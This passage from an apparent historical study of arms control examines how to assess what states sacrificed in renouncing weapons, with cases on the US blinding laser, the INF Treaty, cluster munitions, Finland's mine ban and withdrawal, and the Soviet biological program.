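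The dates are even less helpful for another of the ten weapons, the Dazer, a laser rifle. The Special Operations Command had two prototypes, and news that it had withdrawn them came out nearly three weeks after Perry's announcement. But a spokesman said in the Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (1995) that the command had made the decision before the announcement and not as a direct result of it. He did not know why. The decision may have been purely practical, or someone at the command may have heard about the policy review, which had been going on all summer.

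### Competing explanations

White told the Army only that he had "a variety of reasons" for the cancellation. The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, told reporters that the weapon had little value and that its backpack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else. If those were the real reasons, the United States gave up almost nothing.

Independent evidence supports this view. Soldiers complained about the weight during field tests in the summer of 1994. Human Rights Watch concluded that laser weapons would add little on a battlefield already full of long-range precision arms, and that a soldier firing one would struggle to tell whether he had hit anything. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and so had a reason to find the weapons useless, but it had interviewed people who worked on the laser programs.

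However, the Army had known about the weight for a year when it signed the contract, and the weight had not increased five weeks later. So weight may explain why the program had little support, but not why White stopped it in October. The Army also still wanted the weapon. Its vice chief of staff, General Ronald Griffith, agreed in writing to drop the project but insisted that it complied fully with Pentagon policy and the law of war. The Marine Corps had a validated requirement for a similar laser, ranked fourteenth among 29 items it needed for close combat.

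Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. He was talking about blinding people, while the services' stated purpose was to disable optics, so his remark only appears to contradict the Marines. It is good evidence that the Pentagon lost little by renouncing deliberate blinding, but much weaker evidence that the Army's laser was useless.

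Public protest fits the timing better. Human Rights Watch had publicized a weapon that few members of Congress knew about, and 51 of them had complained. John Gresham, an Army manager of the successor project, told Haystead that the public stigma of laser weapons had led to its demise. Gresham had reason to blame campaigners rather than the product, but his account agrees with The Spokesman-Review, which reported that the Pentagon was giving in to protests.

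Protest alone does not explain the sequence either. It was at least as loud in August, and the Army signed anyway. Perry's policy then made it possible to keep the weapon, because it covered only lasers "specifically designed" to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. It arguably did not cover a laser aimed at someone using binoculars. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had chosen the words to protect its existing programs, and the Army evidently read them that way for the next five weeks.

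The third explanation is fear of such lasers in enemy hands. Bacon said the United States hoped to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon and wanted to lead by giving it up. American forces were vulnerable, since few of their modern tactical weapons worked without optical sensors. McCall thinks China's marketing may have been the biggest spur to the international ban, and that it contributed to the American change of policy. Human Rights Watch's later memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* describes an argument from the expert meetings before the treaty, that rich countries could keep such lasers to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. According to the memorandum, this argument helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers.

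If this was the main reason, giving up the laser was a sacrifice and a sensible bargain. But a Chinese laser could just as well have made American officers want one of their own, and the Marines justified their requirement partly by the threat of enemy lasers.

The talks probably prompted the final decision to cancel the Laser Countermeasure System. In Vienna the American delegation said that "specifically designed" would cover a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged delegates to write this into the protocol, and by 5 October they had. Army lawyers had already listed impairing the vision of a person using an optical device among the system's functions, so buying it had become awkward. White stopped it on 5 October. No published document connects his decision to the talks, and he may have made it earlier, but it is hard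 to see what else had changed since August.

### What the Army kept

The Army kept some of the money and used it for a Target Location Observation System, which finds enemy optics by their reflections, as the cancelled weapon did, but has no stronger beam to fire at them. According to Haystead, Sanders, which had developed the old system, was to build 249 of the new ones for $16.8 million. Human Rights Watch gives the same figure for the August contract with Sanders, so the Army may have redirected that contract.

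The Army therefore lost the ability to jam optics with a rifle-mounted laser, but it could still find them. Once soldiers had located a gun sight, they could shoot at it with ordinary weapons. Shooting was only a partial substitute, because a laser could have worked silently, with less risk of revealing the soldier's position, and might have disabled a sensor that was hard to hit with a bullet.

The outcome was similar for Stingray, a larger laser for armoured vehicles. In 1997 soldiers were testing it in exercises, but only for detecting optics, and it had no production funding. The Army had already left it out of its budget request for 1996, before Perry changed the policy.

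Dazzling lasers, meant to impair sight only temporarily, also survived. In July 1998 Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding lasers since 1995, but listed nine laser programs that still worried it, some of which it feared were the old weapons with a less obvious ability to blind. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008) notes that American troops in Iraq used dazzlers at checkpoints to warn approaching drivers, which the protocol permits.

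The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently, but not their production. It exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, expressly including their use against optical equipment. Arkin saw this inclusion as a loophole. Doswald-Beck, who took part in the negotiations for the ICRC, argued that it could not excuse firing at someone with binoculars, because the beam would pass through the lenses and blind that person directly. If Arkin was right, the United States could have joined the protocol and kept the Laser Countermeasure System, so cancelling it was partly voluntary.

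The American delegation also supplied much of the wording, and the Senate committee reports that the text was based on the Pentagon's own policy. A state gives up little by joining a ban it wrote to match its own policy, but this policy was new. As recently as 1988, Army lawyers had concluded in a memorandum reproduced by the ICRC that lasers were lawful even as weapons against people.

In January 1997 Clinton told the Senate that American forces did not need blinding lasers. His message is more credible than most such assurances because it also asked for a reservation to protect the military use of incendiary weapons, so he was not calling every unpopular weapon worthless. But the Pentagon had cancelled the laser by then, and a government can easily say it does not need a weapon it has already given up.

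### How much the laser cancellation cost

The smallest plausible estimate of the loss is the fifty prototypes, which the Army would probably have received because it had signed the contract. The largest is the planned 2,500 weapons, at a total program cost of $275 million. Before full production, the weapon would have had to pass another review, due in early 1997.

The record of earlier laser weapons suggests heavily discounting the Laser Countermeasure System's planned production when estimating what the United States gave up. By some estimates, the country had spent more than $400 million on tactical laser weapons over about two decades without fully fielding one. If, for illustration, the system had a one-in-four chance of reaching full production, the expected loss was about 625 weapons. The program had got further than the earlier ones, but the weapon was still too heavy and there were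 no settled tactics for using it.

Even supporters of such lasers described a rather specialized tool. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Dont hinder development of laser countermeasures* defends them as precise, with a beam less than 16 inches wide at a mile, and effective only when the enemy optic is pointing at the soldier. It calculates that scanning a modest sector of the battlefield would take more than three hours. This is a good answer to the charge that the lasers would cause mass blindness, but it also makes them sound less useful in a large battle. The United States probably gave up a minor capability that it might never have fielded in large numbers.

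### Missiles already in the field

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, is a much clearer case of giving up working weapons. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 of them.

| Country | Missiles | Number eliminated |
|---|---|---:|
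| United States | Ground-launched cruise missiles | 443 |
| | Pershing II | 234 |
| | Pershing IA | 169 |
| | **Total** | **846** |
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 |
| | SS-12 | 718 |
| | SS-23 | 239 |
| | SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 |
| | Ground-launched cruise missiles | 80 |
| | **Total** | **1,846** |

Some of these missiles were no great loss, like the battleships scrapped after 1922. The SS-4 and SS-5 dated from around 1960, and the Soviet Union was already replacing them. It had not yet deployed its 80 cruise missiles, and the American Pershing IAs were in storage. Excluding these three groups, the United States still gave up 677 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,611. These were modern enough to be useful, and both governments had paid to build and operate them. Judging this loss doesn't require guessing whether the weapons would have worked or whether a legislature would have bought them, as it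 does with the laser.

It is uncertain how long the two sides would otherwise have kept the missiles. For the United States, this depends partly on Moscow, because NATO decided in 1979 to deploy the new missiles while offering to negotiate limits on both sides' forces. Without a deal, the United States would probably have finished its deployment, so it gave up a real capability, though one it had always been prepared to trade.

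The Soviet baseline is harder to estimate because the country's politics changed before the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985 and suspended new deployments of intermediate-range missiles in Europe the following month. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for a treaty in return. He was eager to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and might have withdrawn many of the missiles without a treaty. If so, the same political change led to both the treaty and the missile cuts, and fewer of the cuts can be attributed to the treaty itself.

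This argument is plausible for the early 1990s, when the Soviet Union was withdrawing or cutting many other nuclear weapons. It is less convincing for 1987. Suspending deployments is a much smaller step than destroying 654 SS-20s, and Gorbachev announced the troop cut a year after signing the treaty, when relations had already improved partly because of it. He also gave up the SS-23 over the objections of Soviet officers, who put its range at only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum. He could hardly have expected to scrap such a new missile soon for other reasons, so the treaty was probably a substantial loss for Soviet forces in its first few years and a smaller one after that.

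### Looking for the reason

A historian can ask whether each of the officials' reasons for ending a program would have applied if no agreement had been in prospect. The laser's 42-pound load would have been a drawback even without the Vienna conference, but officials would have had no wish to set an example there. When officials give both kinds of reason, those they recorded while they still hoped to keep the weapon are better evidence than those they offered after cancelling it. The soldiers' complaints of 1994 are therefore better evidence of the laser's defects than Bacon's briefing, and Griffith's letter is better evidence that the Army still wanted the laser than anything the Pentagon later told the Senate.

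## Exemptions, replacement weapons and later withdrawals

A treaty's text is evidence of what its members refused to give up. An *exemption* is a weapon, use or activity that the text leaves permitted, and a government seldom fights for one unless it expects to need it. Some exemptions are easy to miss because they are part of a definition, as in the blinding laser protocol, which covers only lasers designed to blind permanently. Treaties rarely record who asked for an exemption, so a historian has to work that out from what each government argued for and what its armed forces owned.

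### The cluster munitions treaty

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and kill civilians for years afterward. Norway started talks on a ban in February 2007, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009). The resulting 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons.

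The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and able to detect and attack a single target. Each submunition must also have an electronic device that destroys it if it finds no target, and another that disables it if the first device fails. Sensor-fuzed artillery shells fit this description. Their submunitions scan the ground for a vehicle as they fall, then fire a slug of metal at it.

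Germany, France and Sweden wanted this exclusion, and all three had such shells. The German SMArt 155 and the French and Swedish BONUS each carry two submunitions. ARES's *Munitions Employing Sensor fuzed Submunitions* (2021) examines the German shell alongside the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which has ten canisters with four warheads each, too many to qualify for the exclusion. The United States had stayed out of the negotiations. Australia, which had bought the German shell, also maintains that the treaty permits it, according to the encyclopedia article *Convention on Cluster Munitions*.

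The definition suited the Europeans' own products, but there was also a humanitarian argument for it, since two heavy submunitions that destroy themselves should leave far fewer duds than several hundred cheap ones. Britain's experience suggests that owning a weapon was not enough to get it exempted. Britain wanted to keep an artillery shell whose submunitions, called M85s, had self-destruct fuzes but no sensors, and Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave it up in the last days of the talks. A failed request like this is better evidence of sacrifice than anything in the final text, because Britain lost a weapon it had just argued to keep.

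Germany had destroyed over 573,000 cluster munitions, containing nearly 63 million submunitions, by November 2015, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. It gave up less than that total suggests, because it kept its most modern weapon of the kind, a shell that attacks two vehicles. Germany still lost some capability, since that shell cannot cover a field full of infantry.

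The Convention on Cluster Munitions gave members eight years to destroy their stocks. Its *Overview of Article 3 (stockpile destruction) deadlines* (2025) shows that Germany finished almost three years early and France two. A long deadline is weak evidence that anyone wanted the weapons, because it may only reflect how long contractors need to dismantle them. A request to keep using a weapon during a transition period, such as the one the United States made for its landmines in 1997, is much stronger evidence.

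Article 21 of the convention, a different kind of exemption, lets members take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use the weapons themselves, or ask for them when the choice of munition is entirely their own. The governments that pressed for the article included Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan, all American allies. Canada finished destroying its own stock before the treaty bound it, yet Department of Justice Canada's *An Act to implement the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024) contains exceptions for Canadian forces in these joint operations. Canada was therefore protecting its place in an alliance, and its support for Article 21 is not evidence that it valued cluster munitions.

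### Finland's case for mines

Finland never joined the cluster munitions treaty, partly because it was already giving up antipersonnel mines. In February 2007 Laura Kansikas, head of the foreign ministry's arms control unit, said that cluster weapons would help to replace the mines and that Finland did not want a full ban, according to DefenceTalk (2007). Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor notes that officials later also cited the expense of replacing the cluster munitions. Renouncing mines had made it harder for Finland to renounce cluster munitions, and a historian who studied only one of the two treaties would miss this.

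Finland has a long border with Russia and an army made up mostly of conscripts and reservists. *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2011), the Finnish Government's bill for joining the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, includes the military's argument for antipersonnel mines. The mines stopped enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines around them, guarded ground that nobody was watching, and frightened attackers into moving slowly. The Defence Forces concluded from their studies that without them an invader would advance much faster and more Finns would die. This is unusually good evidence of a cost, because the government included it in a bill that proposed giving up the mines.

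In 2003 a working group from the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the Defence Forces concluded that anti-personnel mines would matter less if Finland stopped planning for a large-scale invasion. A year later the group could not agree on recommendations, and its final report gave the positions of the defence and foreign affairs officials separately. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), the bill for leaving the Ottawa Convention, describes this dispute and adds that the Defence Forces never recommended giving up the mines.

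Finland took fifteen years to join the Mine Ban Treaty. In December 1997 it set a target of 2006, and in 2004 it moved the date to 2012, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019). The government explained that it had lacked the money and the technical means to replace the mines sooner. The treaty offered no transition period, so Finland in effect gave itself one by joining late. Because the government tied the new date to a schedule for buying replacements, the delay is better evidence that it expected a loss than a delay without such a schedule, which could just mean that the treaty was a low priority.

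The Defence Forces had 1,029,763 antipersonnel mines and had destroyed 1,013,571 of them by August 2015, keeping most of the rest for training. The government had estimated that destroying them would cost about €220,000, or roughly 22 cents a mine. That figure does not show what the mines were worth to the army, and the size of the stock is not much better evidence. Germany destroyed 1.7 million but probably sacrificed less, because it decided to do so in April 1996, before the treaty existed.

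### What the replacement money measures

In 2004 defence officials estimated that replacing the mines would cost about €311 million, according to the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee in *Puolustusvaliokunnan lausunto 2/2011 vp* (2011). In a dissent included in that document, three members from the Finns Party cited a 2003 ministry calculation of at least €600 million. They opposed the treaty, so they had a reason to prefer the higher figure.

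The Finnish state granted an extra €200 million for 2009 to 2016. The Defence Forces added €104 million from their own budget for heavy rocket launchers, according to the Finnish Government's *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen jalkaväkimiinat kieltävän Ottawan sopimuksen vaikutuksesta Suomen puolustuskykyyn* (2019), a defence minister's reply to a member of parliament. The 2011 bill includes the launchers in the €200 million, but the committee, the minister and a later military statement describe them as additional to it, so the total was probably about €304 million.

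The extra money was partly a side payment, and it came to about two thirds of what defence officials had said they needed. The Defence Forces could not refuse the treaty, so their loss may have exceeded this amount.

Finland spent much of the money on weapons that the mine ban's definitions leave legal. The treaty bans mines designed to explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. It does not ban anti-tank mines, including those with a device that sets them off if someone tampers with them, nor does it ban charges that a soldier fires on seeing the enemy. Finland bought all of these, as well as night-vision equipment, small drones and devices for locating targets.

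Replacement spending measures the cost of a renunciation only if the replacement does the same job as the old weapon. If it does less, the state has suffered a loss that does not appear in any budget, and if it does more, some of the money has bought something else. Finland's program to replace its mines did less in some ways and more in others. A directional charge can kill far more attackers than a single mine, but somebody has to be there to fire it. A mine works unattended for months, and fear of mines slows soldiers even where there are none. The government acknowledged in 2025 that nothing it bought could fully replace these effects. The program also bought night-vision sights, which are useful in almost any battle.

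In 2011 the Defence Committee judged that the program would replace the mines' capability only at a minimum level, but that the purchases would make the Defence Forces stronger overall. Both can be true, because an army can be better equipped overall and still be worse at holding a forest that it has too few soldiers to watch.

Keeping the mines would also have cost money. Finland had made none since 1981, and the committee pointed out that within a few decades the country would have had to restart production or buy from a state outside the treaty. A fair estimate of the cost of renunciation subtracts that expense, along with the cost of whatever the army would have bought anyway.

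Suppose the army would have bought the rocket launchers anyway, leaving €200 million of the apparent cost. If a quarter of that paid for benefits unrelated to replacing mines, and renewing the old mines would have cost €50 million, the net expense falls to €100 million. These assumptions are only illustrative, but together they reduce the apparent cost by two thirds. The result still excludes the capability that Finland never replaced.

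In March 2019 the Defence Forces signed a contract to test a new charge that jumps into the air and explodes on command. The defence minister said the charge would partly make up for capability lost under the treaty. The military therefore still saw a gap after Finland had made most of the purchases planned in its replacement program.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, citing a greater military threat to the NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Two weeks later, Finland's government began preparing to leave. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty, arguing that it should not deny itself an effective weapon that Russia was using.

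| State | Treaty | Year it joined | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Mines | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Mines | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Mines | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*. In *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributed the decision to the country's defence needs in a worse security environment.

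Finland plans to make the new mines at home. Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* reports that the first should be ready in 2027 and that the Defence Forces did not yet have a reliable cost estimate. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, puts the planned number at a million, almost exactly the number Finland destroyed. Poland has also announced that it will make mines again, for the defences on its eastern border, and Lithuanian officials announced plans for production in 2025.

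### Expected costs and later ones

A withdrawal reveals that a treaty is a burden, but not when it became one. Finland might have left because the treaty had been a serious burden from the start, or because the invasion of Ukraine turned a small burden into a large one. We would expect a withdrawal after 2022 in either case, so the withdrawal barely helps to choose between the two explanations. The documents from before 2012 are more useful.

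Finland knew it was giving something up. The Defence Forces had warned of faster enemy advances and heavier losses, and the government had paid for partial replacements. But the warnings concerned a large-scale invasion, and in its 2012 defence review the government judged that threat small, though not impossible. In its 2024 review, the government required Finland to be ready for a large-scale war lasting years.

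The loss a government expects when it signs is roughly the loss in a war multiplied by the chance of the war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Finland would suffer 2,000 extra casualties if it fought a large invasion without mines. If the chance of an invasion over the life of the plan is 1%, the expected loss is 20 casualties. If the chance rises to 5%, the expected loss is 100. If the fighting in Ukraine also persuades the army that it would suffer 3,000 extra casualties, the expected loss is 150. A government could therefore have judged the expected loss correctly in 2012 and still found it several times larger in 2025.

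The Finnish evidence mostly fits this account. The restraint was costly when Finland signed, though the expected cost was modest because few officials thought an invasion likely. It became much costlier later. The equipment Finland bought to replace the mines will also eventually wear out, and the government noted in 2025 that it would have to replace that capability again.

In *Jalkaväkimiinakiellosta irtautuminen ja jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron salliminen* (2022), the Finnish Defence Forces told parliament that they did not consider antipersonnel mines a critical or necessary capability. This fits poorly with the account above, because the paper is dated 8 June 2022, more than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They reasoned that Russian forces mainly clear minefields with rollers, ploughs and explosives, against which small mines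 do almost nothing, although the mines still slow soldiers who clear by hand. The paper also described directional charges as far more destructive than the stake mines they had replaced.

By 2025 the Defence Forces had concluded that they needed to add the mines back to their arsenal. The withdrawal bill lists the studies from the accession period and from 2024 and 2025 in which the military recognised the mines' value, but it omits the 2022 statement.

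The fighting in between may explain the change. The bill cites the strength of Ukrainian defensive lines that combined mines with obstacles, and Russia's heavy use of infantry after quick armoured attacks failed. That would be a good reason to revise the 2022 view, which was mostly about machines clearing mines. But politics also changed. In 2022 the government's policy was to stay in the treaty, and the study that favoured mines began in the summer of 2024 at the defence minister's request. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from new evidence because the full study is secret, which several organisations complained about when the government asked for comments (Finnish Government, 2025).

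Poland's record suggests that signing the mine ban in 1997 put it at less of a disadvantage. When it signed, it set three conditions for ratifying: all its neighbours had to join, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had to join, and Poland had to find a replacement for the mines. It ratified in 2012 with Russia, China and the United States still outside, so at least two conditions were unmet. It had also destroyed 784,000 mines in 2008 and 2009, well before it had to. Either Poland had overstated its need for mines in 1997, or by 2012 it had stopped worrying about an invasion. In both cases, most of the disadvantage that led it to leave the treaty probably arose later.

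### Withdrawal as a signal

A sceptic could argue that these governments left mainly to show resolve. The four defence ministers presented their recommendation as a message that their countries would use every measure necessary to defend themselves. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on the same day, which suggests political coordination more than three separate military reviews. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said in 2025 that Estonia had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines. The Baltic states had only small stocks when they joined, so they were not trying to recover a large arsenal.

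I find this argument persuasive for Estonia but much less so for Finland. A government that only wanted to send a message could leave the treaty without making any mines. Finland plans to make about as many as it used to have, and its army had explained before 2012 how it would use them. The Finnish government also expected withdrawal to damage its reputation on arms control and make it easier for other states to leave treaties. Accepting that damage shows that Finland wanted something badly, but that could have been either the signal or the mines. Production is better evidence of military need, and it will be stronger evidence if parliament keeps funding it after the publicity has passed.

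The two motives are also hard to separate because mines are partly meant to deter. A Russian planner who expects minefields may decide against an attack, so Finland can benefit before it has laid any mines.

Ukraine, which has the most obvious need for mines, has not been able to withdraw. Under the Mine Ban Convention, if a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal has no effect until the war ends. Ukraine has instead announced that it is suspending the treaty, which Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say it has no right to do, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A count of withdrawals therefore leaves out the member that the ban has probably harmed most.

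## States whose records stay closed

Finland published its army's case for mines in the same bill that proposed giving them up. Few governments do this, and some publish no real defence budget and open no archive. Historians of such states have to rely on foreign intelligence estimates, defectors, inspectors, satellite images, officials' private papers, and the remains of the factories and their products. Most of this is better evidence of a state's capabilities than of its intentions.

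| Evidence | What it can establish about capability | What it can establish about intention |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimates | The rough size and type of a force, often with large gaps | What foreign analysts inferred |
| Defectors | The sites, staff and methods they worked with | Orders they received, and hearsay about decisions above them |
| Inspections | Equipment and materials, where inspectors get access | Sometimes a purpose, if the equipment suits only one |
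| Satellite images | Locations, construction and unusual activity | Very little |
| Private papers | What officials reported to one another, truthfully or not | What officials argued in the years the papers cover |
| Physical remains | Past production and capacity | Whether a plant was larger than a peaceful use required |

When a state's records are closed, historians have to establish whether it gave up the weapon before they ask what it lost by doing so. In the earlier cases, they could assume that the state had given it up.

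### The treaty and the expansion

The Soviet Union began its biological weapons program in 1928. It opposed a British proposal for a treaty against such weapons until 1971, then signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention took effect in March 1975. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the program at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed.

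The exact date of the decision is uncertain. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places it between 1969 and 1971, and reports that a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organization but answered to the military. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the building of Biopreparat's research network to the mid-1970s. These accounts are compatible, since it takes years to turn an edict into laboratories. If the decision came before the signing, Soviet leaders were already planning to cheat when they signed.

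The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention is poor evidence that Moscow planned to cheat. The final American and Soviet text left out the research ban and on-site verification that Britain had proposed, and these omissions helped Moscow to cheat. But Washington agreed to them too, and it had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969.

Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the expanded program. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, put Biopreparat's staff at about 32,000 and the whole program's at over 60,000.

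The Soviet Union renounced biological weapons but did not stop its program, so there was no sacrifice to measure. A historian who didn't check whether the program had stopped could still have made a good argument that Moscow lost nothing under the treaty. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, later said that the program had been so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. With only this evidence, a historian in 1975 would have concluded that the Soviet Union had given up a weapon it no longer wanted, when it was building more laboratories.

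Even the evidence of Soviet doubts is mixed. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, traced a reference to a 1967 decree that ordered preparations to match the American chemical and biological program, but he could not obtain the decree. Zilinskas cites this in support of Domaradskij's account. It seems at least as easy to read it as evidence against that account, since leaders who wanted to end a program would be unlikely to order that it match a rival's.

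### What the defectors knew

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the organization's scale and its work on genetically engineered pathogens. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left in 1992 and later told Congress that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. Both men had managed this work, so they were strong witnesses to what it produced.

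Physical remains support part of the defectors' account. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the US Defense Department dismantled what GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) calls the world's largest anthrax production facility. The plant's size is useful evidence because it does not depend on a defector's honesty.

The defectors knew much less about the decisions made above them. Pasechnik reported that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, had written to the Central Committee around 1970 urging it to apply the new biotechnology to weapons, but Pasechnik knew of the memorandum only from friends. According to Zilinskas, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. The defectors' testimony also left out much of the military side of the program. Alibek thought Biopreparat had over half of the program's staff and facilities, while Zilinskas, in another article,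 calls the military part the larger one.

Witnesses also disagreed about the weapons' intended targets. Alibek said that the "strategic" ones were meant for the United States and other distant countries. Leitenberg found that the known delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and concluded that the targets were in Europe and China. Many of the Soviet scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed also named China. The intended target affects estimates of what the Soviet Union would have lost by obeying the treaty, because it had other ways to fight China but perhaps fewer ways to harm Americans who survived a nuclear exchange.

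Historians can partly correct for these witnesses' motives by comparing accounts from people with different interests. A defector has a reason to make his secrets sound important, and Alibek was working for an American research contractor when he testified. Scientists who stayed in Russia had more reason to play down what they had done. The former weapons scientists interviewed for Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, some of whom had stayed, largely agreed that Ovchinnikov had done most to win political support for the expansion, which is useful evidence given their different motives.

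They also explained Ovchinnikov's motive. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up, and reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not know whether the quotation is genuine. If it is roughly right, the armed forces wanted the weapons less than the size of the program suggests, since some of the people who asked for the money mainly wanted modern laboratories. However, General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military program, does seem to have wanted the weapons themselves.

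### The Katayev papers

Vitaly Katayev worked on defence and arms control for the Central Committee and collected documents on both. The Hoover Institution's *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* describes twenty boxes of his memoranda, diaries and notes. Historians got them without the Russian government declassifying them, so no censor had selected them to support an official story. However, Katayev could only keep what he had access to.

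Hoffman published eight of the documents, from 1989 and 1990. Several concern a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials had always blamed tainted meat. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution proposing to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the United States.

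Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict all Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister called his ministry's wording "unfortunate" and ambiguous, and it was removed from the draft. Two Central Committee officials, one of them Katayev, complained that he had no right to disclose such information.

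In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested against the Soviet biological weapons program. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a history of it that Hoffman describes as very selective. Soviet officials were misleading their own president, so a historian cannot assume that a secret Soviet paper is more candid than a public one. Rival departments could contradict one another at length in the American review of 1969, but the Soviet Foreign Ministry gave way in a day.

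These documents are good evidence that senior officials knowingly concealed the program, but they do not explain why their predecessors had expanded it. Other Soviet papers from the period better indicate what officials valued. Leitenberg reports that in November 1986 officials began discussing whether to destroy the stockpiles and keep the rest of the program. They would have given up little, because their plants could make thousands of tons within a year. An inspector who watched the stocks burn could have certified a large sacrifice even though the state kept most of its capability.

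An omission from the papers is harder to interpret. After 1969 American agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was continuing a secret biological program. If Soviet leaders believed this, they may have expanded their own program because they thought the United States was cheating. Leitenberg thinks the deception had no effect, and notes that it never appears in the Central Committee papers of 1986 to 1992. But papers from those years are weak evidence about the reasons for a decision made in 1971. Leitenberg's interviews with former officials and scientists support his view better.

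The value of such a silence depends on how likely the evidence was to surface. Let *d* be the chance that a historian would have found evidence of a plan if the plan had existed. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that there was no plan by

1 / (1 − *d*)

In a closed state, the chance *d* that a search would find a plan if one existed might be 5%. Starting from even odds, a fruitless search then raises the probability that there was no plan from 50% to only 51%. Anyone who finds no trace of a Chinese plan for some military use of AI is probably in a similar position. If *d* is 90%, as it might be with complete archives, a fruitless search raises the probability to 91%.

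### Estimates, images and inspections

The American government was guessing about the Soviet program while it was reviewing its own. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints a National Intelligence Estimate from February 1969, a joint judgement by the main American intelligence agencies. The agencies reported that recent evidence pointed to Soviet development of biological weapons. They could find no other satisfactory explanation for Soviet work on spreading botulinum toxin through the air. But they had too little evidence to estimate which agents the Soviet Union had, or how much of each.

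This was a reasonable inference about capability. The agencies' only prediction about intention concerned how the Soviet Union might use the weapons, and they thought it highly unlikely to use them in an initial strategic attack. They did not foresee the expansion, but it is hard to blame them, because if Domaradskij was right, Soviet commanders had recently been thinking of closing the program.

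The agencies were bolder about chemical weapons, estimating in 1969 that the Soviet stockpile was around 275,000 tons, though they warned that the figure might be high. Sixteen months later, CIA's *Soviet Offensive Chemical Warfare Capabilities* (1970) acknowledged that there was no evidence on which to base a confident estimate of production or stocks. Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tons. A historian who used the 1969 figure as a baseline could have credited Moscow with giving up several times as many chemical weapons as it had.

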